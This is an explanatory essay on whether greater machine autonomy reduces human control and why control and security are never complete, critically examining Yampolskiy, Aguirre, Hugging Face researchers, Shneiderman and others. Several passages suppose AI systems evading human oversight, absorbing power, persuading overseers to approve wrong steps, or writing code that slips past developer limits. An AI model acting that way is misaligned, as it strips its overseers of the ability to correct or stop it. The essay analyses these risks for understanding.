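# Machine Autonomy and Human Control: Whether One Reduces the Other, and Why Neither Security nor Control Is Ever Complete

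## What do autonomy, control and security mean?

Autonomy is the extent to which a machine's designers let it operate without a person's involvement. Control, in the everyday sense, is people's ability to make a machine behave as they want and to stop it. Two claims recur in the literature of engineering, computer science and public policy. One is that people lose control as machines act more on their own. The other is that nobody can fully control or secure any system, because nobody can foresee and govern every scenario, component and physical effect.

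Both claims apply to machines in general, but AI agents have made them more important. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as creating files, using websites or delegating work to other agents, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is over what words mean. For example, "losing control" can mean that a program ignored an instruction or that humanity can no longer decide its own future, and the first is only weak evidence that the second will happen.

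### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is different from capability, which for a machine means how well it performs tasks, however closely people supervise it. A household thermostat is highly autonomous because it switches the heating on and off for years without anyone's attention, but it can do almost nothing else. An expert engineer who must ask her employer's permission before every step has almost no autonomy, even though she is capable of doing the whole job alone.

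*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same split to software. It treats autonomy as a design decision, because developers can change how often an agent must consult its user without changing its model, tools or surroundings. An agent with excellent test scores has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a weaker one can run alone on a simple, narrow task. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. Software that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

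Researchers do not always distinguish autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests for agents, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This is understandable because people tend to hand more work to machines that do it well, but someone still has to decide to hand it over. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance scheme on this distinction, in which an agent's capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy an organisation should allow it. A rising test score alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has given up control.

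A definition can also settle in advance whether autonomy reduces control. One scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* describes full autonomy as the ability to perform all tasks "without oversight or control", which excludes human control by definition. Defining autonomy by how much a person is involved leaves the question open, because someone can take no part in a machine's steps and still get the result she wanted.

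### Two senses of control

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Similarly, in engineering textbooks, a controller manipulates an input so that some output behaves as desired. Control in this sense is always control of something, and a machine is under control if it does what it is told.

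Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people want control for. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is one or more desired states of the world. This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not attainable, and winning the lottery without cheating, which is physically possible but which nobody can do reliably. A goal that would come about anyway does not count either, so humanity does not control the sunrise. On this account, control of a machine is one means to control in the wider sense.

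People can have control in either sense without the other. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a self-driving car that obeys an order to stop by stopping at once in the middle of a highway, which leaves the passenger worse off. A shepherd with a dog, by contrast, can move a flock where he wants it without directing each sheep. People may also lose control in the wider sense while every machine obeys. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "passive" loss of control, a category from an earlier International AI Safety Report, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they trust the results. In "active" loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around human oversight.

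Goals, for Chin and colleagues, form a hierarchy:

- Ideals sit at the top and supply the reasons for everything else.
- Strategic goals are long-term and abstract, and it is hard to tell early on whether they were mistaken.
- Tactical goals are more definite and serve the strategic ones.
- Operational goals are procedural, and failure usually shows quickly.

The level of a goal depends on whose goal it is. Hiring one more driver is an operational matter for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver. Control also always belongs to someone and applies at some level. The company does not control how its driver steers, and does not need to as long as the parcels arrive. If the driver steals the truck, he is in control of it, but the company has lost control of at least that delivery. If the truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control, but the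 company may still keep its promise to the customer by sending another truck.

Whether humans have control depends on who they are and what they want to achieve, so any measurement of control has to specify the person or group and the goal. For example, a company that hands route planning to software may gain control over its deliveries while its drivers lose control over their working day.

Chin and colleagues' definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so people might still count as in control after giving up every goal their machines made difficult. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by counting the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a loss of control, but that leaves the question of which goals are productive. The narrower sense of control, in which a machine does as it is told, is easier to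 test, but neither sense can replace the other.

Oversight is narrower still. It means a person watching, approving, stopping or correcting what a machine does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" and found that some refer to control and others to oversight. The definitions also disagree about how intelligent the AI must be and whether people could ever regain what they lost. Yet California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already oblige developers to deal with the risk. The Apollo researchers propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though this may take great effort or expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as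 severe as possible, as human extinction would be. Anyone who predicts that control will fail should say which degree they mean.

### Safety and security

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, whether from an attack, an error or the system's own behaviour. Security is the protection of a system against deliberate attack. Usage varies, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm and leaves deliberate harm to "security". Under either usage, a car can drive safely in normal traffic and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical program can keep its data secure and still give biased advice.

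Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to show how an attacker differs from an accident. Alice sends Bob a message together with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the computation. If noise on the line has altered the message, his number will almost certainly differ from hers, and he will know that something went wrong. The checksum is useless against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

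An attacker studies a defence and picks its weakest spot, which noise does not do. This makes *risk* an awkward word in security. Safety engineering usually defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but the book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that probability is misplaced where the cause is an attack. Suppose ordinary use would trigger a flaw once in a billion runs. That figure may be reassuring about accidents, but an attacker who finds the flaw can trigger it on every run.

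The same safeguard can protect against both mistakes and attacks. A mechanical limiter that keeps a centrifuge from spinning too fast works equally well whether a confused operator or malware gave the command.

Security also matters to the debate about control because a machine might search for ways around its restrictions, as an attacker would. Statistics about past failures are some guide to ordinary breakdowns, which resemble noise on a communication line, but they are much less useful for predicting what such a machine will do.

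Official definitions differ on how complete safety has to be. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two definitions of *safety*. One, from a military standard, is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage or loss. The other, from an international software standard, is the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Hardly any working machine meets the military definition taken literally, but many meet the software definition because it requires only an expectation, and only under stated conditions.

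### The two claims, stated exactly

The trade-off claim is that every increase in a machine's autonomy reduces human control. A single case in which autonomy rose and the relevant people's control did not fall would refute it, but not the milder view that more autonomy usually reduces control somewhat. The claim is nearly a tautology if "control" means a person's involvement in each step, but it is a factual claim if "control" means that the machine does as it is told or that people reach their goals.

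Even if true, the claim concerns the direction of change, not the level of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) illustrates this distinction with a formula that uses capability rather than autonomy. The "capability-control gap" is G(t) = A(t) − K(t), where A is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and K is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever A grows faster than K. Suppose A goes from 10 to 30 in some arbitrary unit while K goes from 8 to 16. The gap has grown from 2 to 14, although people's capacity to control AI has doubled, and these figures don't show whether 16 is enough. The paper notes that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, and that control can be inadequate even when AI is well short of human ability across the board, if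 people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

The incompleteness claim is that no system can be fully controlled, where full control means that people can foresee and correct every relevant behaviour and effect. Yampolskiy claims only that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled", and accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. The general claim covers that program only if the system includes the computer, its power supply and the people around it.

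Full control means that people can foresee and correct every relevant effect, so control is incomplete if there is even one effect they cannot foresee or cannot correct. That effect may never occur, or may do little harm if it does. Incompleteness therefore does not imply that control will fail or that it is not enough. The Titanic, which Chin and colleagues use as an example, could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg ruptured five. If it had ruptured only four, the crew would have lost control of part of the ship but probably still reached New York.

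The same paper accepts that control is never complete but rejects the inference that it is therefore inadequate. It argues that nobody has "absolute control": no one can be certain of reaching a goal or guarantee that the means will work flawlessly, no system can respond to every disturbance, and anyone who works through other people gives them some control. Yet people still have enough control to run delivery companies. Concluding that incomplete control is not enough requires another premise, about how much harm the uncontrolled remainder could do and how likely that harm is. Yampolskiy's premise is that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. That premise needs its own defence, as does the opposite assumption that whatever remains uncontrolled will be small.

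Claims of this kind also come in three strengths, which call for different evidence:

| Strength | What it means | What would support it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessarily | Full control contradicts stated axioms or physical law | A proof | An error in the proof, or axioms that do not fit real machines |
| In practice | Full control is possible in principle, but cost, time or complexity puts it out of reach | Engineering estimates | A cheaper or simpler method |
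| So far | Nobody has achieved it | The record | One success |

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, noticed that people use "impossible" to mean both "mathematically proven to be impossible" and "I can't see any way to do that". Much of the evidence about present AI shows only what developers have not managed so far. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers still cannot fully prevent general-purpose systems from doing even well-known harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. This is a serious finding about current methods, but it doesn't prove that every possible method would fail.

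### Where researchers pursue the question

From 11 to 13 June 2025 the University of Louisville in Kentucky hosted a workshop called Limits to Control. The announced participants included Yampolskiy and the researchers Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry. The organisers thought the hypothesis that people can keep *enough* control of increasingly autonomous AI needed serious investigation. They asked how a control mechanism must operate, what limits how well it can track and correct all of an AI's effects, and whether it would keep those effects stable or eventually fail. Sandberg planned to ask whether any of the known theoretical limits to control are informative. Governments and scientists have also taken up the subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

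The field that shares the workshop's name seeks limits that lie in physics or in the signals a system can carry, rather than practical obstacles, and hopes to derive impossibility theorems from them. Its statement of aims, *Limits to Control*, reserves "fully autonomous" for machinery that keeps learning new functions and maintains its own parts without needing humans or any other organic life. Neither a thermostat nor an office agent that runs unsupervised for a week comes close to meeting this unusually demanding definition. Safety requires only surroundings in which humans can survive, but these must last for hundreds of years in practice and forever in theory. A method of control could satisfy everyone who uses AI agents today and still fail to meet that standard.

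## Why would more autonomy mean less control?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most explicit case for the trade-off claim. His 2020 preprint became a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and both conclude that people can hope for "safer AI" but never for completely safe AI. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He examines only the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. This may be right, but even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control a delivery robot.

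### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" A car that stops in the middle of a highway illustrates only the first kind.

- Explicit control: the car takes the words literally and stops at once.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
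- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and pulls in at the first rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because by its estimate the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The car makes more of the decisions as control moves from explicit to delegated. Yampolskiy claims that every kind of control gives up either safety or control. Explicit control leaves the passenger in charge but exposes her to her own mistakes, and people give careless, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Delegated control may keep her safe but puts the car in charge. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his argument for the website Daily Philosophy, he concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".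 He also thinks merging people with machines would not help, because the human brain would become the slow part and eventually drop out.

The argument is weakest on the two middle cases. *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument, and a commenter objected that it treats two extremes and dismisses everything between them without support. Yampolskiy can dismiss the middle cases because he sets out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty, and they do fail that test. But a car that pulls onto the shoulder gives the passenger nearly all the safety she could want and nearly everything she asked for. The lack of a guarantee supports the claim that control is incomplete, but it doesn't show that gaining either safety or control means losing the other.

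Yampolskiy's case against delegated control responds to Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He argues that such an AI would serve a hypothetical later humanity, whose values people alive today might reject, so people today would be neither safe nor in control. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A harbour pilot and a ship's captain both want to bring the ship in undamaged, and the pilot is useful because she knows where the rocks are. The objection applies to a machine that replaces people's values, but not to one that only knows better how to serve them.

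Yampolskiy also poses a dilemma about malicious users that he considers particularly hard to escape. If AI refuses the orders of malicious people, everyone else loses the freedom to use it as they see fit, but if it obeys them, everyone may lose much more than control. The first half of the dilemma depends on counting every refusal as a loss of control. A car that refuses to drive into a crowd removes one option, but hardly any owner has a goal that requires it. Still, the manufacturer or a legislator, rather than the owner, will usually decide which orders the car refuses.

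### The "Disobey!" paradox

For explicit control, Yampolskiy offers an argument closer to a mathematical proof, modeled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a statement that refers to itself. Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" The AI violates the order if it disobeys, but also if it obeys, because obeying this order means disobeying. From this, Yampolskiy concludes that safe explicit control is impossible.

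Let *p* stand for "the AI obeys this order". The order is to make *p* false, so the AI obeys exactly when it does not, or *p* ↔ ¬*p*. No behaviour can make that true, so this part of the reasoning is sound.

However, the paradox does not depend on the servant being an AI. A butler or a voice-operated lamp told to "Disobey!" faces the same problem. Because the paradox applies equally to the simplest and most intelligent servants, it cannot show that control falls as autonomy or capability rises.

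Yampolskiy's paradox also doesn't show that the person failed to get anything she wanted. If a car can only drive and stop, "Drive" and "Stop" each select one of those actions, but "Disobey!" selects neither. The passenger can still make the car do either by asking, so she has as much control over its behaviour as before, even though her order failed. Yampolskiy contrasts his paradox with orders that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The logic does differ, since only "Disobey!" refers to itself, but neither order describes anything a machine could do. Chin and colleagues limit control to plausibly attainable goals, so by their definition neither order would count as a test of control.

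Yampolskiy says that "disobey my orders" would create the paradox equally well, but that depends on which orders the speaker means. If she means her earlier orders, the machine can comply by doing the opposite of what they required, and there is no paradox.

The argument does establish that no machine can obey every sentence that has the form of an order. Full control is therefore impossible if it is defined as obedience to all possible orders. The paradox does not rule out full control in the sense of foreseeing and correcting what a machine does. Results about undecidable questions, for which no single procedure gives the right answer in every case, are a more serious challenge to that kind of control because they concern what programs do rather than what people tell them.

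### The curves of autonomy and control

Yampolskiy illustrates the trade-off with a diagram in which a system's autonomy rises and human control falls as the system becomes more capable. He thinks people can at best reach an equilibrium, where they give up some capability to keep some control, and accept some autonomy.

Yampolskiy gives no data for either curve in the diagram, and it is hard to see where he could have found any. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that neither the capability of AI nor people's capacity to control it has an agreed measure on a single scale, and calls its own formula for the gap between them "conceptual shorthand". Yampolskiy drew the curves as he did because he believes the claim, so they are not evidence for it.

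The drawing puts capability on the horizontal axis, so it also assumes that more capable systems will be more autonomous. It cannot represent a highly capable system that must ask permission at every step. The accompanying text goes further and calls increased autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety", which treats a claim about machines as a definition. The Daily Philosophy version is more careful because it says a more capable AI is also better able to make people safe.

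Yampolskiy accepts that a system at the equilibrium point could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of partial safety where humanity's survival is at stake. If limited risk is acceptable at the equilibrium, the important question is where that point lies, which no one can determine from a drawing without units.

### The slow chief executive

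Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relies on no paradox. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he argues that meaningful human control has five requirements. People must be able to:

- understand the system
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency.

He believes that this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He also believes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "absorb" power rather than give people power the way a tool does.

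One of Aguirre's reasons is that control is adversarial. People who try to keep a superintelligence within limits are in a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are, and he expects their original limits to fail. This assumes that the machine's goals conflict with its limits. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar argument, that humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if they had the choice. Carlsmith finds this "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because people, unlike chimpanzees, would control many aspects of how they build and empower their more intelligent successor.

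Aguirre's more original argument is meant to hold even if the machine's goals match ours perfectly. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate her company does. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describes the consequences in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025). Multiple work weeks pass while she sleeps. Her staff mean well, but they cannot run a company that stops whenever she is unavailable, so they find bureaucratic ways around her and take over as many decisions as they can.

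Each hour of the executive's time is 50 hours for the company, so while she sleeps for eight hours, the company works for 400, or nearly 17 days. One of her weeks lasts 350 company days. If she works 40 hours a week, the company gets roughly one working week of her attention per company year. Suppose it needs her approval for one decision every company hour, and each takes her six minutes to consider, which is five hours for the company. Even if she never slept, she could approve only one request in five, and the queue would keep growing. She could approve requests without reading them, let her staff decide most of them, or make the company wait and run at a fifth of its speed.

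No one rebels in any of this, which is why Aguirre thinks the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought makes control "either impossible or meaningless" even over a perfectly aligned superintelligence. The executive is too slow if she insists on deciding everything, and if she signs whatever her staff recommend, they are making the decisions. In the executive summary of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, a system could do 100 days' worth of human thinking while a person slept for eight hours.

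But the difference in speed alone doesn't show that the slow executive has lost control. Directors and shareholders already govern companies on a few days' attention a year, because they choose the goals and the managers and leave the rest alone. Whether she can do the same depends on what irreversible harm could happen in the 17 days that pass while she is asleep. If she can undo any mistake the next morning, the speed gap costs her money. If a mistake can destroy the company in an afternoon, her authority to correct it does little good.

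People could also change the ratio. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power that AI may use, partly to prevent it from operating too quickly. He also accepts that developers might be able to build controlled superintelligence by gradually expanding the capability of formally verified systems, which are mathematically proved to meet a precise specification. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. So although he calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable", his conclusion is about what people can achieve in practice on their present course.

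Aguirre sees the danger in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, rather than in autonomy itself. He recommends "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of them.

### Risk at each level of autonomy

The arguments of Yampolskiy and Aguirre are mostly about superintelligence. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, write about ordinary AI agents. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, arrange agents by how much of a program's operation the AI model determines:

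| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
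| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

To find out how risk changes with the level of autonomy, they collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they judged that more autonomy meant more risk. For example, an agent that can use a bank account to buy things for its user can also empty the account. For other values, the effects were mixed. A more autonomous agent needs less guidance, so it can be more helpful and efficient if it is accurate.

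Part of the risk comes from how many steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. An inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool in a single step, and in a long task later steps build on earlier errors. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A person who checks every tenth step could catch many errors before they spread, but would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

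Mitchell and colleagues object to full autonomy because developers may no longer decide what the agent can reach. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can block it from communicating with outsiders. But an agent that writes and runs new code might open a security hole that no developer foresaw. The paper's definitions of full autonomy are inconsistent, however. Its table requires only that the model create and execute code, while its introduction requires that it do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that tests its own scripts in a sealed-off environment meets only the table's definition, but only the introduction's definition implies that an agent can get past its developers' limits.

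Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a nuclear launch, but it is weak evidence that a router is riskier than a simple processor. The paper contains no accident rates for agents at different levels, so its claim that risk grows with autonomy is a well-organised judgement. Its claim that people cede more control at each higher level is true by definition.

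### Dependence

An older worry is that people could lose control "passively", even without a superintelligence or an agent that writes its own code. Machines come to make better decisions than people in some area, so people let them decide. As society grows more complicated, people lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually they cannot take them back. Yampolskiy quotes a version of this from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people and injured 23 to bring it to public attention. In that version, people gradually become so dependent on machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide", although nobody deliberately hands over power and no machine seizes it. Other writers whom Yampolskiy quotes add that human skills may decay through lack of use.

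Competition would speed up the loss of control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and that some agents will become so embedded in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives that they are hard to turn off. Aguirre also expects control to fail, partly because of competitive races and economic pressure to delegate. A company that keeps a person in charge of each decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

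The research group AI Impacts sets out a related case in *Argument for AI x-risk (existential risk) from loss of control through inferiority*. In this argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people assign it most decisions, and it can often obtain others by manipulation. Humans then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human values. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" as it works.

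The step from "most decisions" to "control of the future" is the doubtful one, because decisions differ in importance. A spam filter makes more decisions in a day than its owner does, but it has no influence over her career. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that automation reduces people's direct control over specific decisions, but argues that they can protect their control over pivotal ones if AI systems stay under human authority, owe duties of loyalty like those of a professional adviser, and help people foresee the consequences of their choices. This answers part of the worry, but it does not help if people can no longer make the pivotal decisions intelligently, which is the situation Kaczynski described.

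Dependence is also different from loss of control. Many people would die if a modern city switched off its electricity for a month, yet its engineers can still repair the grid, extend it or replace a power station. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegating to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Those conditions can disappear one at a time. A hospital loses an alternative when the last staff who can schedule operations by hand leave, even if the scheduling software has never made a mistake and the director can still overrule it.

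### What the arguments rest on

Several of these claims are true by definition. If control means that a person makes the decision, then delegated control is no control, and an agent higher on Mitchell and colleagues' scale leaves people with less of it. Yampolskiy's statement that autonomy is synonymous with reduced safety is another, as is the "Disobey!" paradox, which follows from what an order is. None of these claims could turn out false, but for the same reason they cannot be used to predict whether a passenger will arrive where she wanted to go.

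The arguments about the slow chief executive and the accumulation of errors depend on speed and complexity, so they would apply even to a machine with excellent intentions. People can test them by comparing how long a mistake takes to become irreversible with how long someone needs to notice and correct it, and engineers can change both times. Complexity may be harder to deal with than speed, because slowing a machine down gives people more time to examine its reasoning, but they still may not be able to follow it.

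Aguirre's claim that control is adversarial and Yampolskiy's objection to an AI that serves a future humanity apply only when goals conflict. In such conflicts, a machine's capability matters more than its autonomy. A very capable machine with harmful goals could be dangerous even if a person had to approve every step, because it might persuade her to approve the wrong ones.

Dependence comes from human habits, so it could happen even with machines that are no more intelligent than today's and have no goals of their own. This makes the argument from dependence the easiest of these arguments to apply to the present. The argument is also a prediction about what people tend to do, so people can prove it wrong by behaving differently. For example, a hospital that makes its staff schedule operations by hand one day a month loses some efficiency but keeps the ability to take the work back.

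## Can autonomy and control rise together?

For decades, engineers pictured automation as dividing a fixed amount of control between a person and a machine, so that the person lost whatever the machine gained. The best-known version is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and waits for approval, and one level higher it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top, it decides everything and ignores human input.

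The scale describes who makes a decision, so the person's part in it shrinks as the level rises. It is sensible to record this for an underwater arm, but the scale doesn't measure whether the operator recovers the object on the seabed. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The Society of Automotive Engineers followed the same pattern with its six levels for cars, which run from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can handle every situation that a human driver can.

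### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single line with human control at one end and automation at the other misled designers into thinking they had to choose between the two. He admits that he printed the line in his own textbook, and he replaces it with a square that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. Playing the piano involves a lot of human control and hardly any automation. An airbag is the reverse, because nobody has time to decide whether it should inflate. A mousetrap has little of either, and a well-designed elevator or phone camera has a lot of both.

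A phone camera sets the aperture and focus by itself and compensates for shaking hands and poor light. The screen shows the user the picture she would get, and she decides where to point the phone, whether to use the flash and when to press the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend standing behind it, she can correct this by touching her friend's face on the screen. Afterwards she can crop the picture or change its brightness.

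A phone camera makes many decisions that a photographer with a manual camera makes herself, yet most people can probably get the picture they want more reliably with a phone. If control means reaching one's goals, this is a counterexample to the claim that more autonomy always reduces it. If control means making each decision, the phone's owner has less of it than the photographer. A professional who wants to choose the aperture for every shot may lose control in both senses, unless the phone has a manual setting.

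Shneiderman's example of pain relief in hospitals shows why combining human control with automation can be better than either alone, because the patient knows how much pain she feels and a machine is better at working out how much morphine is safe. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount that the patient cannot adjust. A more automated pump could vary the dose with the time of day and readings from body sensors, but these do not measure how much pain she feels. A trigger she squeezes to release morphine solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose, so such pumps typically block another dose for six to ten minutes and limit the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design would keep the trigger but use sensors and machine learning to choose a dose suited to the patient and her disease, while a control centre monitored hundreds of pumps.

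The Boeing 737 MAX shows how combining autonomy with human control can fail. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Two of the aircraft crashed. The cockpit had a manual override, but pilots can hardly use one properly if they don't know about the system it overrides.

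Shneiderman doesn't claim that every machine can combine high automation with high human control. He accepts that airbags and pacemakers must act without waiting for human approval, and he judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but inadequate human control. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures for both axes, so where he places a device on his square is a judgement, as Yampolskiy's curves are. Relying on judgement matters less for Shneiderman's argument, because a single convincing example refutes the trade-off claim.

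### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that developers can choose the level, they give an example in which the AI model, its tools and its computer stay the same and only the way it works with the user changes. The user in the example wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

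| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete her code | Plan the work, choose the sources, ignore any suggestion and write everything herself |
| 3, consultant | Plans and carries out the research, and asks for her preferences along the way | Request changes to the plan, comment on the findings, pause the agent and have it redo steps |
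| 5, observer | Does all the research and analysis and delivers a finished report | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

At level 2, the user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 4, the agent contacts the user only if it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something that requires the user's approval.

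The example supports Feng and colleagues' thesis that autonomy is a design decision, since the same capable model can work at any level. But it does not show that the user keeps her control as autonomy rises. She can change any sentence at level 1 but can only stop the agent at level 5. If a level 5 agent misunderstands her question, she has to throw the work away and start again. She may still get the report she wanted, and Feng and colleagues accept that her involvement could make it worse if the material is too complex for her to follow. If she does get it, she has control in the sense of reaching her goal, but that control depends on the agent having understood her request.

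Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To find that level, evaluators would let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add help from a user until it succeeded often enough. This test partly undermines their distinction between capability and design decisions, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how often it is required to consult someone. A very capable agent could pass the test alone and count as level 5 even if its developer made it ask permission at every step.

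Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. Safin and Balta (2026) reply in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that organisations cannot choose the two independently in practice. People have fewer chances to correct an agent that works alone, so it should have less power to do damage. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries for staff could run with little supervision, because it cannot alter official records. An agent that submits contracts is much riskier to leave unsupervised.

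Safin and Balta distinguish whether someone must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. A government office could let an agent write any number of draft case notes, since a caseworker can correct a draft, but require a person to submit the final version. That would raise autonomy with little loss of control, though the office would still have to pay someone to read the drafts.

The office could also make the agent pause at a fixed step, or let it decide when to ask for help. Letting the agent decide saves more time, but works only if it recognises its own limits. If it fails to notice a mistake, people may never hear about it.

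### Tracking and tracing

Governments and campaigners faced a similar problem with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions. They argue that a highly autonomous system can be under human control if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

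Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change to match if the reasons or facts were different. Good results alone do not prove this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, but was really detecting snow in the background. It was not tracking wolves, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

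Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, because no single person meets both requirements.

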